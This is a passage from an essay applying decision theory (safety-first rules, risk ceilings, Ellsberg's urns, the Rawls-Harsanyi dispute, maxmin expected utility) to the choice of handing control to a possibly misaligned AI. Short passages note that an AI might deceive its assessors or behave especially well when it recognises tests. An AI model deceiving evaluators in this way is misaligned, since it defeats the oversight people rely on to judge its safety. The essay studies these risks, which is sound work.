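K is a fixed penalty for disaster. With a floor of 20 on the handover table, partial delegation scores 75 − 50p and full handover scores 100 − 100p − Kp. The two scores are equal when K = 25/p − 50. Refusing full handover whenever p is above 10% therefore implies a penalty of 200, and refusing it whenever p is above 1% implies a penalty of 2,450, on a scale from 0 to 100. Giving the avoidance of disaster absolute priority would make the penalty infinite.

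A penalty of 2,450 might look absurd, or it might mean that a payoff of 0 was far too high for permanent catastrophe. To calculate the penalty, people have to say how much benefit they would give up for a little more safety, which they can avoid if they only set a ceiling on the probability of disaster. Arzac advised finding the best option at every possible ceiling before choosing a ceiling. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) describes a later version from Levy and Levy that takes a weighted average of ordinary utility and the probability of clearing the floor.

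### Where to put the floor

Small changes in the floor can make a large difference to the exact probabilities of disaster:

| Floor d | Keep control | Partial delegation | Full handover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to just under 25 | 0 | 0 | p |
| 25 to just under 40 | 0 | p | p |
| 40 to just under 75 | 1 | p | p |
| 75 to just under 100 | 1 | 1 | p |

If the floor moves from 39 to 41, keeping control goes from counting as perfectly safe to counting as certain disaster, although nothing about the world has changed. Investors can at least use bankruptcy as a natural floor. Arzac describes it as the level below which people have to drastically change how they live or operate. For a handover, someone might set the floor just above permanent catastrophe, at a loss people could still recover from, or at the present situation, and these floors lead to different choices.

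*Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) offers a reason to choose the lowest of these. It notes that Roy and Kataoka assume survival comes first, and argues that irreversible failure itself requires people to evaluate survival separately from performance. That reasoning applies to the loss of everything, but it doesn't obviously apply to a setback from which people can recover.

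A high floor can also encourage gambling. Under Arzac's formula, someone already below the floor will accept a fair bet for a chance to get above it. Markowitz considered this a defect. Arzac replied that such bets can make sense for people trying to reach subsistence, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. Kokotajlo's two countries on the brink of war are in a similar position. If their leaders regard the present course as a disaster, safety-first reasoning favours the handover.

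Roy's rule also ignores how far a result falls below the floor. At a floor of 60, partial delegation and full handover are equally likely to fail, but failure yields 25 under partial delegation and 0 under full handover. The average shortfall would separate them. With p at 0.1, it is 3.5 for partial delegation and 6 for full handover. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) takes severity into account in a similar way. It proposes sorting advanced AI systems by expected harm and fixing the response to each level in advance.

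None of these repairs provides an estimate of p, the probability of misalignment. Roy's investors didn't need to know the shape of the distribution, but the mean and standard deviation of a handover both depend on p. An estimate of p is unnecessary only when an option can't fall to the floor, as with partial delegation when the floor is 20, or when every credible estimate leads to the same answer. For example, if estimates run from 0.2 to 0.8, full handover exceeds a 5% ceiling on the probability of disaster at every estimate. Info-gap robustness, a later method, keeps the required result but measures how wrong the best estimate could be before an option misses it.

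### One hundred small steps

Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The passenger declines, of course. A ceiling of 2% per decision would have allowed the jump, and would allow another one at the next bridge. After a hundred such bridges, the passengers would have saved a little over eight hours, and the probability that they had died along the way would be:

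1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A society that hands over its decisions in a hundred steps, each with an independent 1% risk of permanent catastrophe, faces the same 63% risk overall. To keep the total at 1%, it would have to limit the risk of each step to about 0.01%. A ceiling on risk therefore means little until people say whether it applies to a single decision, a year or the whole process.

Repeating a gamble can make an overall loss less likely. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson discusses a colleague who turned down a single coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100, but said he would accept a hundred of them. Over a hundred tosses, the chance of ending with a loss falls from 50% to about 0.04%. Samuelson thought the colleague was reasoning badly, since the most he could lose had grown to $10,000. Money won on one toss can repay money lost on another, but if a handover to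 a misaligned AI is permanent, later successes can't make up for it.

The 63% figure depends on the risks being independent. If all hundred steps give authority to the same AI, and the only danger is that it was misaligned from the start, the total risk is still 1%. Training a new model for each step could add a new risk each time.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If a company compares each model only with its last one, every model can pass as only slightly riskier while the overall risk keeps rising.

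### Numerical ceilings for frontier AI

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This partly answers Arzac, because it leaves a range in which safety can be weighed against cost.

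In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the AI researcher Stuart Russell proposes a much lower ceiling on the probability of human extinction. He reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Some developers' own estimates are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year, which is more than a million times Russell's upper figure of one in 100 million.

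Russell's ceiling is only a proposal, and governments have so far let companies set the numbers. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it is harder to detect that a company has broken its framework if the framework is vague.

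Most of the frameworks are vague about how much risk the company would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining this. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still found thresholds largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A *capability threshold* requires safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a biological weapon, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes direct limits on risk as more principled but harder to apply.

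Proving compliance with a limit like Russell's would be very hard. Showing from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years without a disaster. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power instead calculate the risk from tests and the known failure rates of parts, but AI has no equivalent method yet. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that reliable methods of estimating the risks are lacking, and that companies may underestimate the risks, deliberately or not.

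The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability of disaster. The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes his precedent, Arthur Compton, who said he approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes that national authorities check the work. For systems strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, a company would submit a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a level that the authorities choose. Systems strong in all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control them.

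An AI might also interfere with its own assessment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that mature safety fields don't face this problem. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that an AI has deceived its assessors, and a one in 100 chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe, the risk from deception alone is one in 100,000. That is a thousand times Russell's looser limit, however small a risk the assessors calculated.

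## 1954 to 1975: the case for expected value and the dispute over Rawls

Roy's rule and the ceilings that followed it need a probability of disaster, which nobody can calculate for a handover. Savage argued in 1954 that consistent people choose as if they had such probabilities anyway, and his argument soon prevailed. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) recalls that maximin and related rules were the leading approach to uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, and that expected value then replaced them.

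### What Savage proved

Savage inferred probabilities from choices. Suppose someone would rather win $100 if an AI turns out to be misaligned than win $100 if a card from a shuffled pack is a heart. The prize is the same, so presumably they think misalignment is more likely than a heart, which puts p above one quarter. If they would rather bet on a red card than on misalignment, p is below one half. Finer comparisons would narrow the range.

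This only works if the person's choices are consistent in the sense Savage's axioms define. Some of the axioms match conditions on Milnor's list, such as ordering and domination. Another requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Worst-case rules conflict mainly with two further axioms, the sure-thing principle and continuity.

Savage proved that if someone's preferences meet all the axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution, and a *utility* (a number for how much the person values an outcome) for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher:

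expected utility = sum over all states of (probability of the state × utility of the outcome in that state)

The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to hold. Someone can satisfy every axiom with p at 0.001 or at 0.9, without evidence for either. Savage also admitted that people feel sure of some probabilities and unsure of others, and that his theory could not make this difference precise. The theorem also doesn't show that people obey the axioms, or that they should. Anyone who rejects averaging has to reject an axiom, so the dispute is then about whether the axioms are justified.

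### The sure-thing principle and continuity

According to the *sure-thing principle*, if two options give the same result in some state, that result should not affect which option people prefer. Suppose parliament may ban advanced AI next month, and a ban would leave society equally well off whether it had planned to keep control or to delegate partially. People who would choose partial delegation if they knew the ban would fail should choose it now, however good or bad life under the ban would be. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of choice was so readily accepted.

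Someone who follows maximin violates this principle. If life under the ban is worth 40, the worst payoffs are 40 for keeping control and 25 for partial delegation, so they keep control. If life under the ban is worth 10, both options have a worst payoff of 10, so they are indifferent. The principle is closely related to Milnor's column linearity, which maximin also violates.

*Continuity* requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer a gamble between A and C to a guaranteed B, if the chance of C is low enough. On the handover table, A could be full handover to an aligned AI, worth 100, B could be keeping control, worth 40, and C could be permanent catastrophe. There must then be some chance of catastrophe, perhaps one in a trillion, that the person would accept to try for 100 instead of taking a certain 40. Savage couldn't assume known probabilities, so his version requires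 that people can divide the world into events so unlikely that attaching a terrible outcome to any one of them would not reverse a preference.

A floor that no gain can outweigh violates this axiom, because it requires refusing the gamble however small the chance of catastrophe. Harsanyi considers this the basic problem with maximin. He writes that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

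One could reply that extinction isn't like a traffic accident, and that nothing compares with it. A person can hold this view consistently and keep Savage's other axioms. But in reality, unlike in the table, keeping control also carries some risk of catastrophe, for example from nuclear war. Someone who gave absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would have to choose whichever option made it least likely, even if the difference were one in a trillion and the safer option made everyone miserable. If AI could reduce the risk of war, they might have to hand control to it.

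### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Ellsberg described two problems in which sensible people violate Savage's axioms and still want to after thinking it over.

One of them uses two urns, each with 100 balls. The first contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the second contains exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour it is, they would rather bet on the second urn than the first. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black in the first urn would each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because the two must add up to one.

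The other problem tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning and bet IV exactly a two-thirds chance, while the chances for II and III depend on the unknown mixture.

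No single set of probabilities fits this pattern. Someone who prefers I to II must consider red more likely than black. Someone who prefers IV to III must consider black or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore black more likely than red. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, and yellow pays the same for both bets within each pair, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV.

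The older rules for choosing without probabilities don't explain the pattern either. All four bets pay $0 at worst and $100 at best, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank them equally. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret is $100 for each bet. Ellsberg points out that people usually propose these rules for complete ignorance, but his bettors know that a third of the balls are red.

Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz returned to complete ignorance in 1972. According to Arrow's summary in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), their axioms again make the choice depend only on the best and worst outcomes. Maximin is the most pessimistic rule of this kind. A handover seems closer to Ellsberg's urn than to complete ignorance, since people know something about how developers train and test an AI, but not enough to fix p. For such intermediate cases, Itzhak Gilboa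 and David Schmeidler later proposed a rule that judges each option by its lowest average across a set of probabilities.

Ellsberg relied mainly on asking people what they would do. Some of his colleagues obeyed the axioms, some broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them but felt guilty. Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg last tested him.

Experimenters have since found the same aversion to unknown probabilities many times, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call it ubiquitous. Its cause is less clear. Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people who show it also tend to make mistakes about compound lotteries, in which one random draw determines the odds of the next. In a 2015 experiment by David Kelsey and Sara le Roux, people's choices about urns poorly predicted how cautiously they played a game against another person.

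Even a very common choice may be a mistake, and if Halevy's finding explains most of the aversion, this one may be a mistake in arithmetic. Ellsberg's evidence is better than a survey of habits because his colleagues understood the axioms and had time to reconsider, but sophisticated people can also persist in an error. One argument that they did so supposes that people may toss a coin to choose their colour before drawing from the unknown urn. If the fraction of red balls is r, their chance of winning is 0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r), which is one half whatever r is, just as in the known urn. However, Ellsberg's subjects could not freely choose a colour, and neither can people facing a handover. To cancel out their uncertainty about the AI in this way, they would need an option that turns out well if the AI is misaligned, such as the crash defence programme.

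### Rawls's defence of maximin

Harsanyi attacked maximin in response to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the most famous argument for it. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or interests. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which requires the rules to make the worst-off people as well off as possible.

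Rawls didn't think maximin was a good guide to uncertain choices in general. He thought it made sense in situations with three features:

- People have little or no basis for estimating the probabilities.
- They care very little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee.
- The other options could lead to results they could hardly accept.

The three conditions work best together, though Rawls later said that ignorance of the probabilities mattered least. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has since based a version of the precautionary principle on them.

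The handover table doesn't fit this description well. People may have no basis for estimating p, and a payoff of 0 from full handover would be unacceptable. But they could recover from the payoff of 25 that partial delegation might bring. They also have good reason to care about gains above 40, since the best payoff is 100. Rawls's argument therefore gives little support to keeping control here.

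Maximin looks more reasonable when the gains from handing over control are small. Suppose an aligned AI raised the payoff to only 41 under partial delegation and 42 under full handover, with the payoffs for a misaligned AI unchanged. Keeping control would then look wise, but someone who maximised expected value would also keep control whenever p, the probability of misalignment, was above about 6%. This illustrates Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives reasonable advice only when it almost agrees with expected value. A follower of Rawls could answer that the two rules still give different advice when p might be anywhere between 1% and 20%, which is the sort of case Rawls's argument is meant for.

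### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In Harsanyi's best-known example, someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin favours the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be.

This objection seems decisive against Wald's rule. It has less force against Rawls because two of his three features are missing. Air travellers know roughly how rare crashes are, and this one cares a great deal about the better job.

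Harsanyi's other examples concern the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to save one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is worse off. It also requires a society to spend its spare resources on training that barely helps a severely disabled person rather than on teaching a gifted mathematician, however much more the mathematician would benefit.

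Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that the principle is meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi found this astonishing, since one can easily replace the two patients with several hundred thousand and ask how a health service should divide its budget. He seems right that the principle can't be defended by scale alone. Arrow gives a similar example, in which medical treatments barely keep some people alive and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Rawls expected such conflicts not to arise in practice, because in a just society gains for the better off would also raise the position of the worst off. Arrow answers that maximin and adding up utilities would then recommend the same policies.

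In the same 1974 paper Rawls insisted that his principle of fairness and the maximin rule for uncertain choices were "two very different things", and gave reasons for the principle that didn't depend on the rule. If those reasons are good, they support helping the worst off, but they don't show how to choose when p is unknown. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men disagreed about morality more than about decision theory. On this reading, Rawls kept probabilities out of his thought experiment to represent ideals such as autonomy and reciprocity. People deciding on a handover have too little evidence about p, but they have no such moral reason to ignore the evidence they do have.

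### Infinite risk aversion

Economists also charged Rawls with assuming that people have an unlimited aversion to risk. Arrow shows what this means with a family of scoring rules, in which a number a measures how averse to risk someone is. With known probabilities, the score of an option with positive payoffs is:

score = (average of payoff⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a)

The score is the guaranteed payoff that the person would consider just as good as the option. As a grows, it falls towards the option's worst payoff, so maximin is the limit of expected utility as risk aversion becomes infinite. For partial delegation, with p at only 0.01, the scores are:

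| Risk aversion a | Score for partial delegation | Choice between it and keeping control |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | Partial delegation |
| 10 | 39.6 | Keep control |
| 100 | 26.2 | Keep control |

The worst payoff is 25, and raising a far enough brings the score as close to 25 as one likes, even if p is one in a billion. Arrow adds that the utilities in Harsanyi's theory already reflect people's dislike of risk, so Rawls was wrong to think that averaging them assumes indifference to risk.

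The usual reply is that all this assumes the probabilities are known. Risk aversion is an attitude to gambles with known odds, and someone comfortable with those can still avoid Ellsberg's mixed urn. People who refuse a bet with an unknown chance of loss might accept it if they were sure the chance was 1%. Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, treats risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". The people behind his veil of ignorance are cautious because they are choosing once and permanently, and shouldn't agree to anything they might find impossible to live with. This also applies to an irreversible handover. But the economist Sidney Alexander pointed out that a rule can be just as hard to live with if it makes people give up a huge benefit so that someone else can gain a tiny one.

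Harsanyi thinks people can't avoid using probabilities by refusing to state them. If people are offered a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they think the chance of winning is at least one half or at most one half. In the same way, he says, people who follow maximin act as though the worst case were certain or nearly certain.

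Ellsberg's urns are a problem for this argument. Some probability will fit any single bet, but there may be none that fits a whole set of them. The same is true of choices made by maximin. On the original handover table, someone using the rule chooses as though p were 1. If the table also includes the crash defence programme, whose worst payoff comes with an aligned AI, they judge that option as though p were 0. Nobody believes both, so maximin doesn't seem to be a very pessimistic estimate of p. That answers the charge of hidden probabilities, although it doesn't make the rule more attractive.

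There are also many positions between those of Rawls and Harsanyi. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak uses more recent decision theory to argue that the interests of worse-off people should count for more than those of the better-off, but should not be the only interests that count.

### What people chose behind a veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested what people would choose in a situation like the one Rawls described. At universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, they put students into groups of five and taught them four principles for distributing income. A group could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest.

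In the basic version, each student first practised alone by choosing principles and drawing a slip from a bag. The slip assigned the student to an income class and paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. On one slip, a student in the lowest class received $1.30 under the principle that maximises the lowest income and 60 cents under the one that maximises the average. The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and had to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. The chosen principle determined the set of payoffs, and each student received one at random.

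Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three in four chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. In North America the typical minimum was between $10,000 and $11,500 a year, slightly above the hypothetical poverty line, while the Polish groups set theirs at nearly $20,000. Rawls's principle remained the least popular when Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran versions with harsher low incomes, with losses from an initial $40 instead of gains, and without any mention of justice.

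The students' reasons were that they didn't want anyone to starve and didn't want to limit what people could earn beyond that. The philosopher Richard Hare had already argued that Rawls's case for maximin supports insurance instead. People insure their houses to rule out a calamity, but they don't spend everything they have on making the worst possible outcome slightly better.

On the handover table, the students' favourite principle would work like the floor of 20, which rules out only full handover. But the students were playing for small sums, and people can favour a mistaken principle for the same reasons they favour a mistaken bet. They were also voting on average *income*, while Harsanyi's principle concerns average *utility*. An extra $1,000 matters far more to a poor family than to a rich one, so someone who wanted the highest average utility might well vote for a minimum income.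 The experiments are therefore strong evidence against maximin but much weaker evidence against Harsanyi's principle.

### Caution without a floor

The same point applies to the handover table. With catastrophe at 0, losing everything is only 40 points worse than keeping control, while success is 60 points better. Someone who finds this absurd can keep averaging and change the number. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, the expected value of full handover becomes:

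100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

Partial delegation is still worth 75 − 50p, so full handover is now best only when p is below 25/1,050, or about 2.4%. Other values give other limits:

| Value of catastrophe | Full handover is best when p is below |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% |
| −100 | 16.7% |
| −1,000 | 2.4% |
| −10,000 | 0.25% |

Setting catastrophe at −1,000 has the same effect here as Arzac's fixed penalty of 1,000 for disaster. People can choose the number by asking what chance of catastrophe would make them indifferent between keeping control and gambling on a payoff of 100. Continuity implies that such a chance exists. If it is one in a million, catastrophe counts as roughly −60 million, and full handover is best only when p is below about one in 2.4 million.

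Expected value can therefore be as cautious as anyone likes, short of absolute refusal. For any finite value of catastrophe, some p is low enough to justify full handover, while someone following maximin will refuse it at every p above zero. This difference may not matter much in practice, since nobody is likely to show that p is below one in 2.4 million.

A more practical disagreement is over whether to delegate partially or keep control. If catastrophe is valued at −1,000, people whose estimates of p range from 0.2 to 0.8 can all reject full handover without agreeing on a figure. But they still can't agree on partial delegation, because the better choice changes at p = 0.7. Giving catastrophe an even lower value doesn't help, because neither partial delegation nor keeping control risks it.

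Ellsberg's bettors can't express their caution through utilities either. Their bets pay $100 or nothing, and no change in how much they value those results would explain why they prefer the known odds. They value a bet less because they don't know its probability, which Savage's axioms forbid. Changing the payoffs can't settle whether people may treat partial delegation the same way and keep control because they can't defend any value for p.

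## 1989 onwards: maxmin expected utility and the problem of new evidence

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, relaxed Savage's axioms just enough to let people value a bet less because they don't know its probability. They suggest that people know too little about Ellsberg's mixed urn to settle on one *prior*, a probability distribution that someone holds before new evidence arrives. People consider a set of priors instead, calculate each bet's expected utility under every prior in the set, and judge the bet by the lowest result:

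score = lowest expected utility across all priors in the set

Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*. It is the same as maximising expected utility if the set contains only one prior, and the same as Wald's maximin if the set contains every possible prior. In the second case, for each option, some prior in the set makes that option's worst state certain.

To see how this explains Ellsberg's choices, suppose someone thinks that his urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones could hold anywhere from 20 to 40 black balls. Each bet pays $100:

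| Bet | Wins on | Fewest winning balls out of 90 | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| I | Red | 30 | $33 |
| II | Black | 20 | $22 |
| III | Red or yellow | 50 | $56 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 | $67 |

Bet I beats bet II, and bet IV beats bet III, the pattern that no single prior could produce. Bet II does worst if there are few black balls, and bet III does worst if there are many, so the person judges them by different priors.

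Gilboa and Schmeidler say the idea wasn't new and credit the statistician Cedric Smith with proposing an interval of priors in 1961. They added a proof of exactly which preferences fit the rule.

### Hedging

Their proof replaces an axiom called *independence*, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, whatever C is.

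This ignores hedging. Suppose p, the probability of misalignment, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. Keeping control then scores 40, and full handover scores 20, its expected value at p = 0.8. Now mix each of them half and half with the crash defence programme, which pays 10 if the AI is aligned and 90 if it is misaligned:

| Half-and-half mixture | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned | Lowest expected value |
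|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep control and crash programme | 25 | 65 | 29 |
| Full handover and crash programme | 55 | 45 | 47 |

The ranking has reversed because the crash programme does well in exactly the cases where full handover fails. Someone who dislikes not knowing p has good reason to value that.

Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require mixing with C to preserve a preference only when C is worth the same in every state, a condition they call *certainty-independence*. Mixing both options with a guaranteed 60 gives 50 for keeping control and 40 for full handover, so keeping control is still preferred.

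They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*. If someone finds two options equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, if someone doesn't mind which colour they bet on in Ellsberg's unknown urn, letting a coin choose the colour must be at least as good as betting on either one.

The remaining axioms are the familiar ordering, continuity and a weak form of domination. The theorem is that someone's preferences satisfy all these axioms if and only if some utility function and some set of priors make the formula above match their choices. The set is convex, so if it includes 0.1 and 0.6 as values of p, it also includes every value in between. There is only one such set unless the person is indifferent between all options.

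As with Savage's theorem, the probabilities come from the person's choices. The set need not include every value of p that the person thinks possible, and two people with the same evidence may have different sets because one is more cautious. The set doesn't rank its priors by likelihood. The person judges each option by the prior that is worst for that option, but doesn't have to believe that prior, since it can differ between options. If p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, they judge full handover as if p were 0.8 and the crash programme as if p were 0.1.

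### The upper limit on p

On the original handover table, the scores for four ranges of p are:

| Range of p | Keep control | Partial delegation | Full handover | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 40 | 60 | 70 | Full handover |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 40 | 45 | 40 | Partial delegation |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 40 | 35 | 20 | Keep control |
| 0 to 1 | 40 | 25 | 0 | Keep control |

The rule need not be as cautious as maximin. In the first row, people following it hand over everything despite admitting that the chance of catastrophe may be 30%, which nobody following maximin would do. They can also assign catastrophe a lower value. At −1,000 instead of 0, full handover in the first row scores −230, and partial delegation has the highest score, 60.

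But the choice of set determines the decision. None of the three options improves as p rises, so only the top of the range matters. The preferred option changes when the upper limit passes 0.5 and again when it passes 0.7, the same boundaries as for a single p. People who couldn't agree on a value for p have to agree on the highest value worth taking seriously, which the theorem doesn't help them do. If they include the most pessimistic estimates, their upper limit is close to 1 and they keep control, as they would under maximin. If they exclude every estimate above 0.3, they choose the same option as a confident optimist would.

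### A report that people would pay not to read

Savage complained that someone following maximin could ignore excellent evidence. Maxmin expected utility handles his kind of case better. The free safety test passes every aligned AI and wrongly passes one misaligned AI in a hundred. Suppose p, the probability that the AI is misaligned, is between 0.1 and 0.8. Handing over control only after a pass has a lowest expected value of 100 × 0.2 + 39.6 × 0.8 ≈ 52, which is higher than the 40 from always keeping control. After a pass, even someone who started with p at 0.8 should lower it to about 0.04, so they would still hand over control. Someone following maxmin expected utility would ignore a pass only if their set included values of p above about 0.993, which a pass doesn't lower enough to justify a handover.

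Less reliable evidence causes a new problem. Suppose people know that p is exactly 0.4, so full handover is worth 60 and is the best option. They can read a free safety report that classifies the AI as aligned or misaligned. The report is either right or backwards. Nobody knows the probability q that it is right, but everyone knows that q doesn't depend on whether the AI is aligned. A backwards report is somewhat plausible, since some AI models recognise tests and a misaligned one might behave especially well in them.

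The standard way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. This gives:

p after "aligned" = 0.4(1 − q) / (0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q)

p after "misaligned" = 0.4q / (0.4q + 0.6(1 − q))

| Probability q that the report is right | p after "aligned" | p after "misaligned" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

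Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, p could be anything from 0 to 1 after either verdict. Someone using maxmin expected utility would then keep control and get 40. They can foresee this before opening the report. Leaving it unread gives them an expected 60, so they would give up as many as 20 points to avoid reading it.

This widening of the range, whatever the evidence turns out to be, is called *dilation*. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that it conflicts with a familiar result about expected value. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone with a single prior never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. They can pick the best option for each possible finding, and the average of those best results can't be lower than the average result of any one option.

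Someone with a single value for q would follow the report if q were 0.9, do the opposite if q were 0.1, and ignore it if q were 0.5, with expected values of about 71, 71 and 60 respectively. No value of q gives less than 60. Reading the report is therefore at least as good as not reading it under every prior in the set, yet someone following the rule would pay to avoid reading it.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a similar example with marbles. Two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects one urn, and a bet on drawing a black marble from it wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once someone following the maxmin rule learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's lowest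 expected value is −1 and they refuse it. They would have paid any amount below 1 not to learn which urn it was. Bradley and Steele remark that a sensible person who found such evidence unhelpful would ignore it.

The problem remains even if people know that the report is at least as reliable as a coin toss, so that q is at least 0.5. They would then hand over after "aligned" and keep control after "misaligned". This plan is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 if the report is right and 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 if it is backwards, so its expected value is 24 + 52q. At q = 0.5 that is 50, which is 10 less than the 60 they expect from handing over without reading the report, so they would still give up as much as 10 points to leave it unread. The plan is sure to be worth at least 60 only if they know that q is at least about 0.69. In this example, developers could solve the problem by showing that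 their safety reports are right at least seven times in ten.

### Plans that people abandon

Before the report arrives, the best plan is to hand over control regardless of what the report concludes, which is worth 60 for every q. After reading it, people following the rule want to keep control instead. Predictably abandoning a plan when nothing unexpected has happened is called *dynamic inconsistency*.

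In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) think that such results discredit the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They argue that anyone who defends those choices has to accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information and decisions that depend on money already spent.

Their example about money already spent works like this in Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. People can pay $3 for a ticket that wins $10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow. If it isn't, they may bet on red or black, for another $10 prize and at no further cost. The lowest expected winnings, after subtracting the price of the ticket, are:

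| Plan | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---:|
| No ticket, then bet on red | $3.33 |
| No ticket, then bet on black | $0 |
| Ticket, then bet on red | $0.33 |
| Ticket, then bet on black | $3.67 |

The best plan is to buy the ticket and then bet on black, because black and yellow together certainly cover 60 balls. Someone without a ticket should bet on red. If both stick to their plans and the ball isn't yellow, they make different bets with the same information and the same prize available, although the only difference between them is that one holds a ticket that is now worthless.

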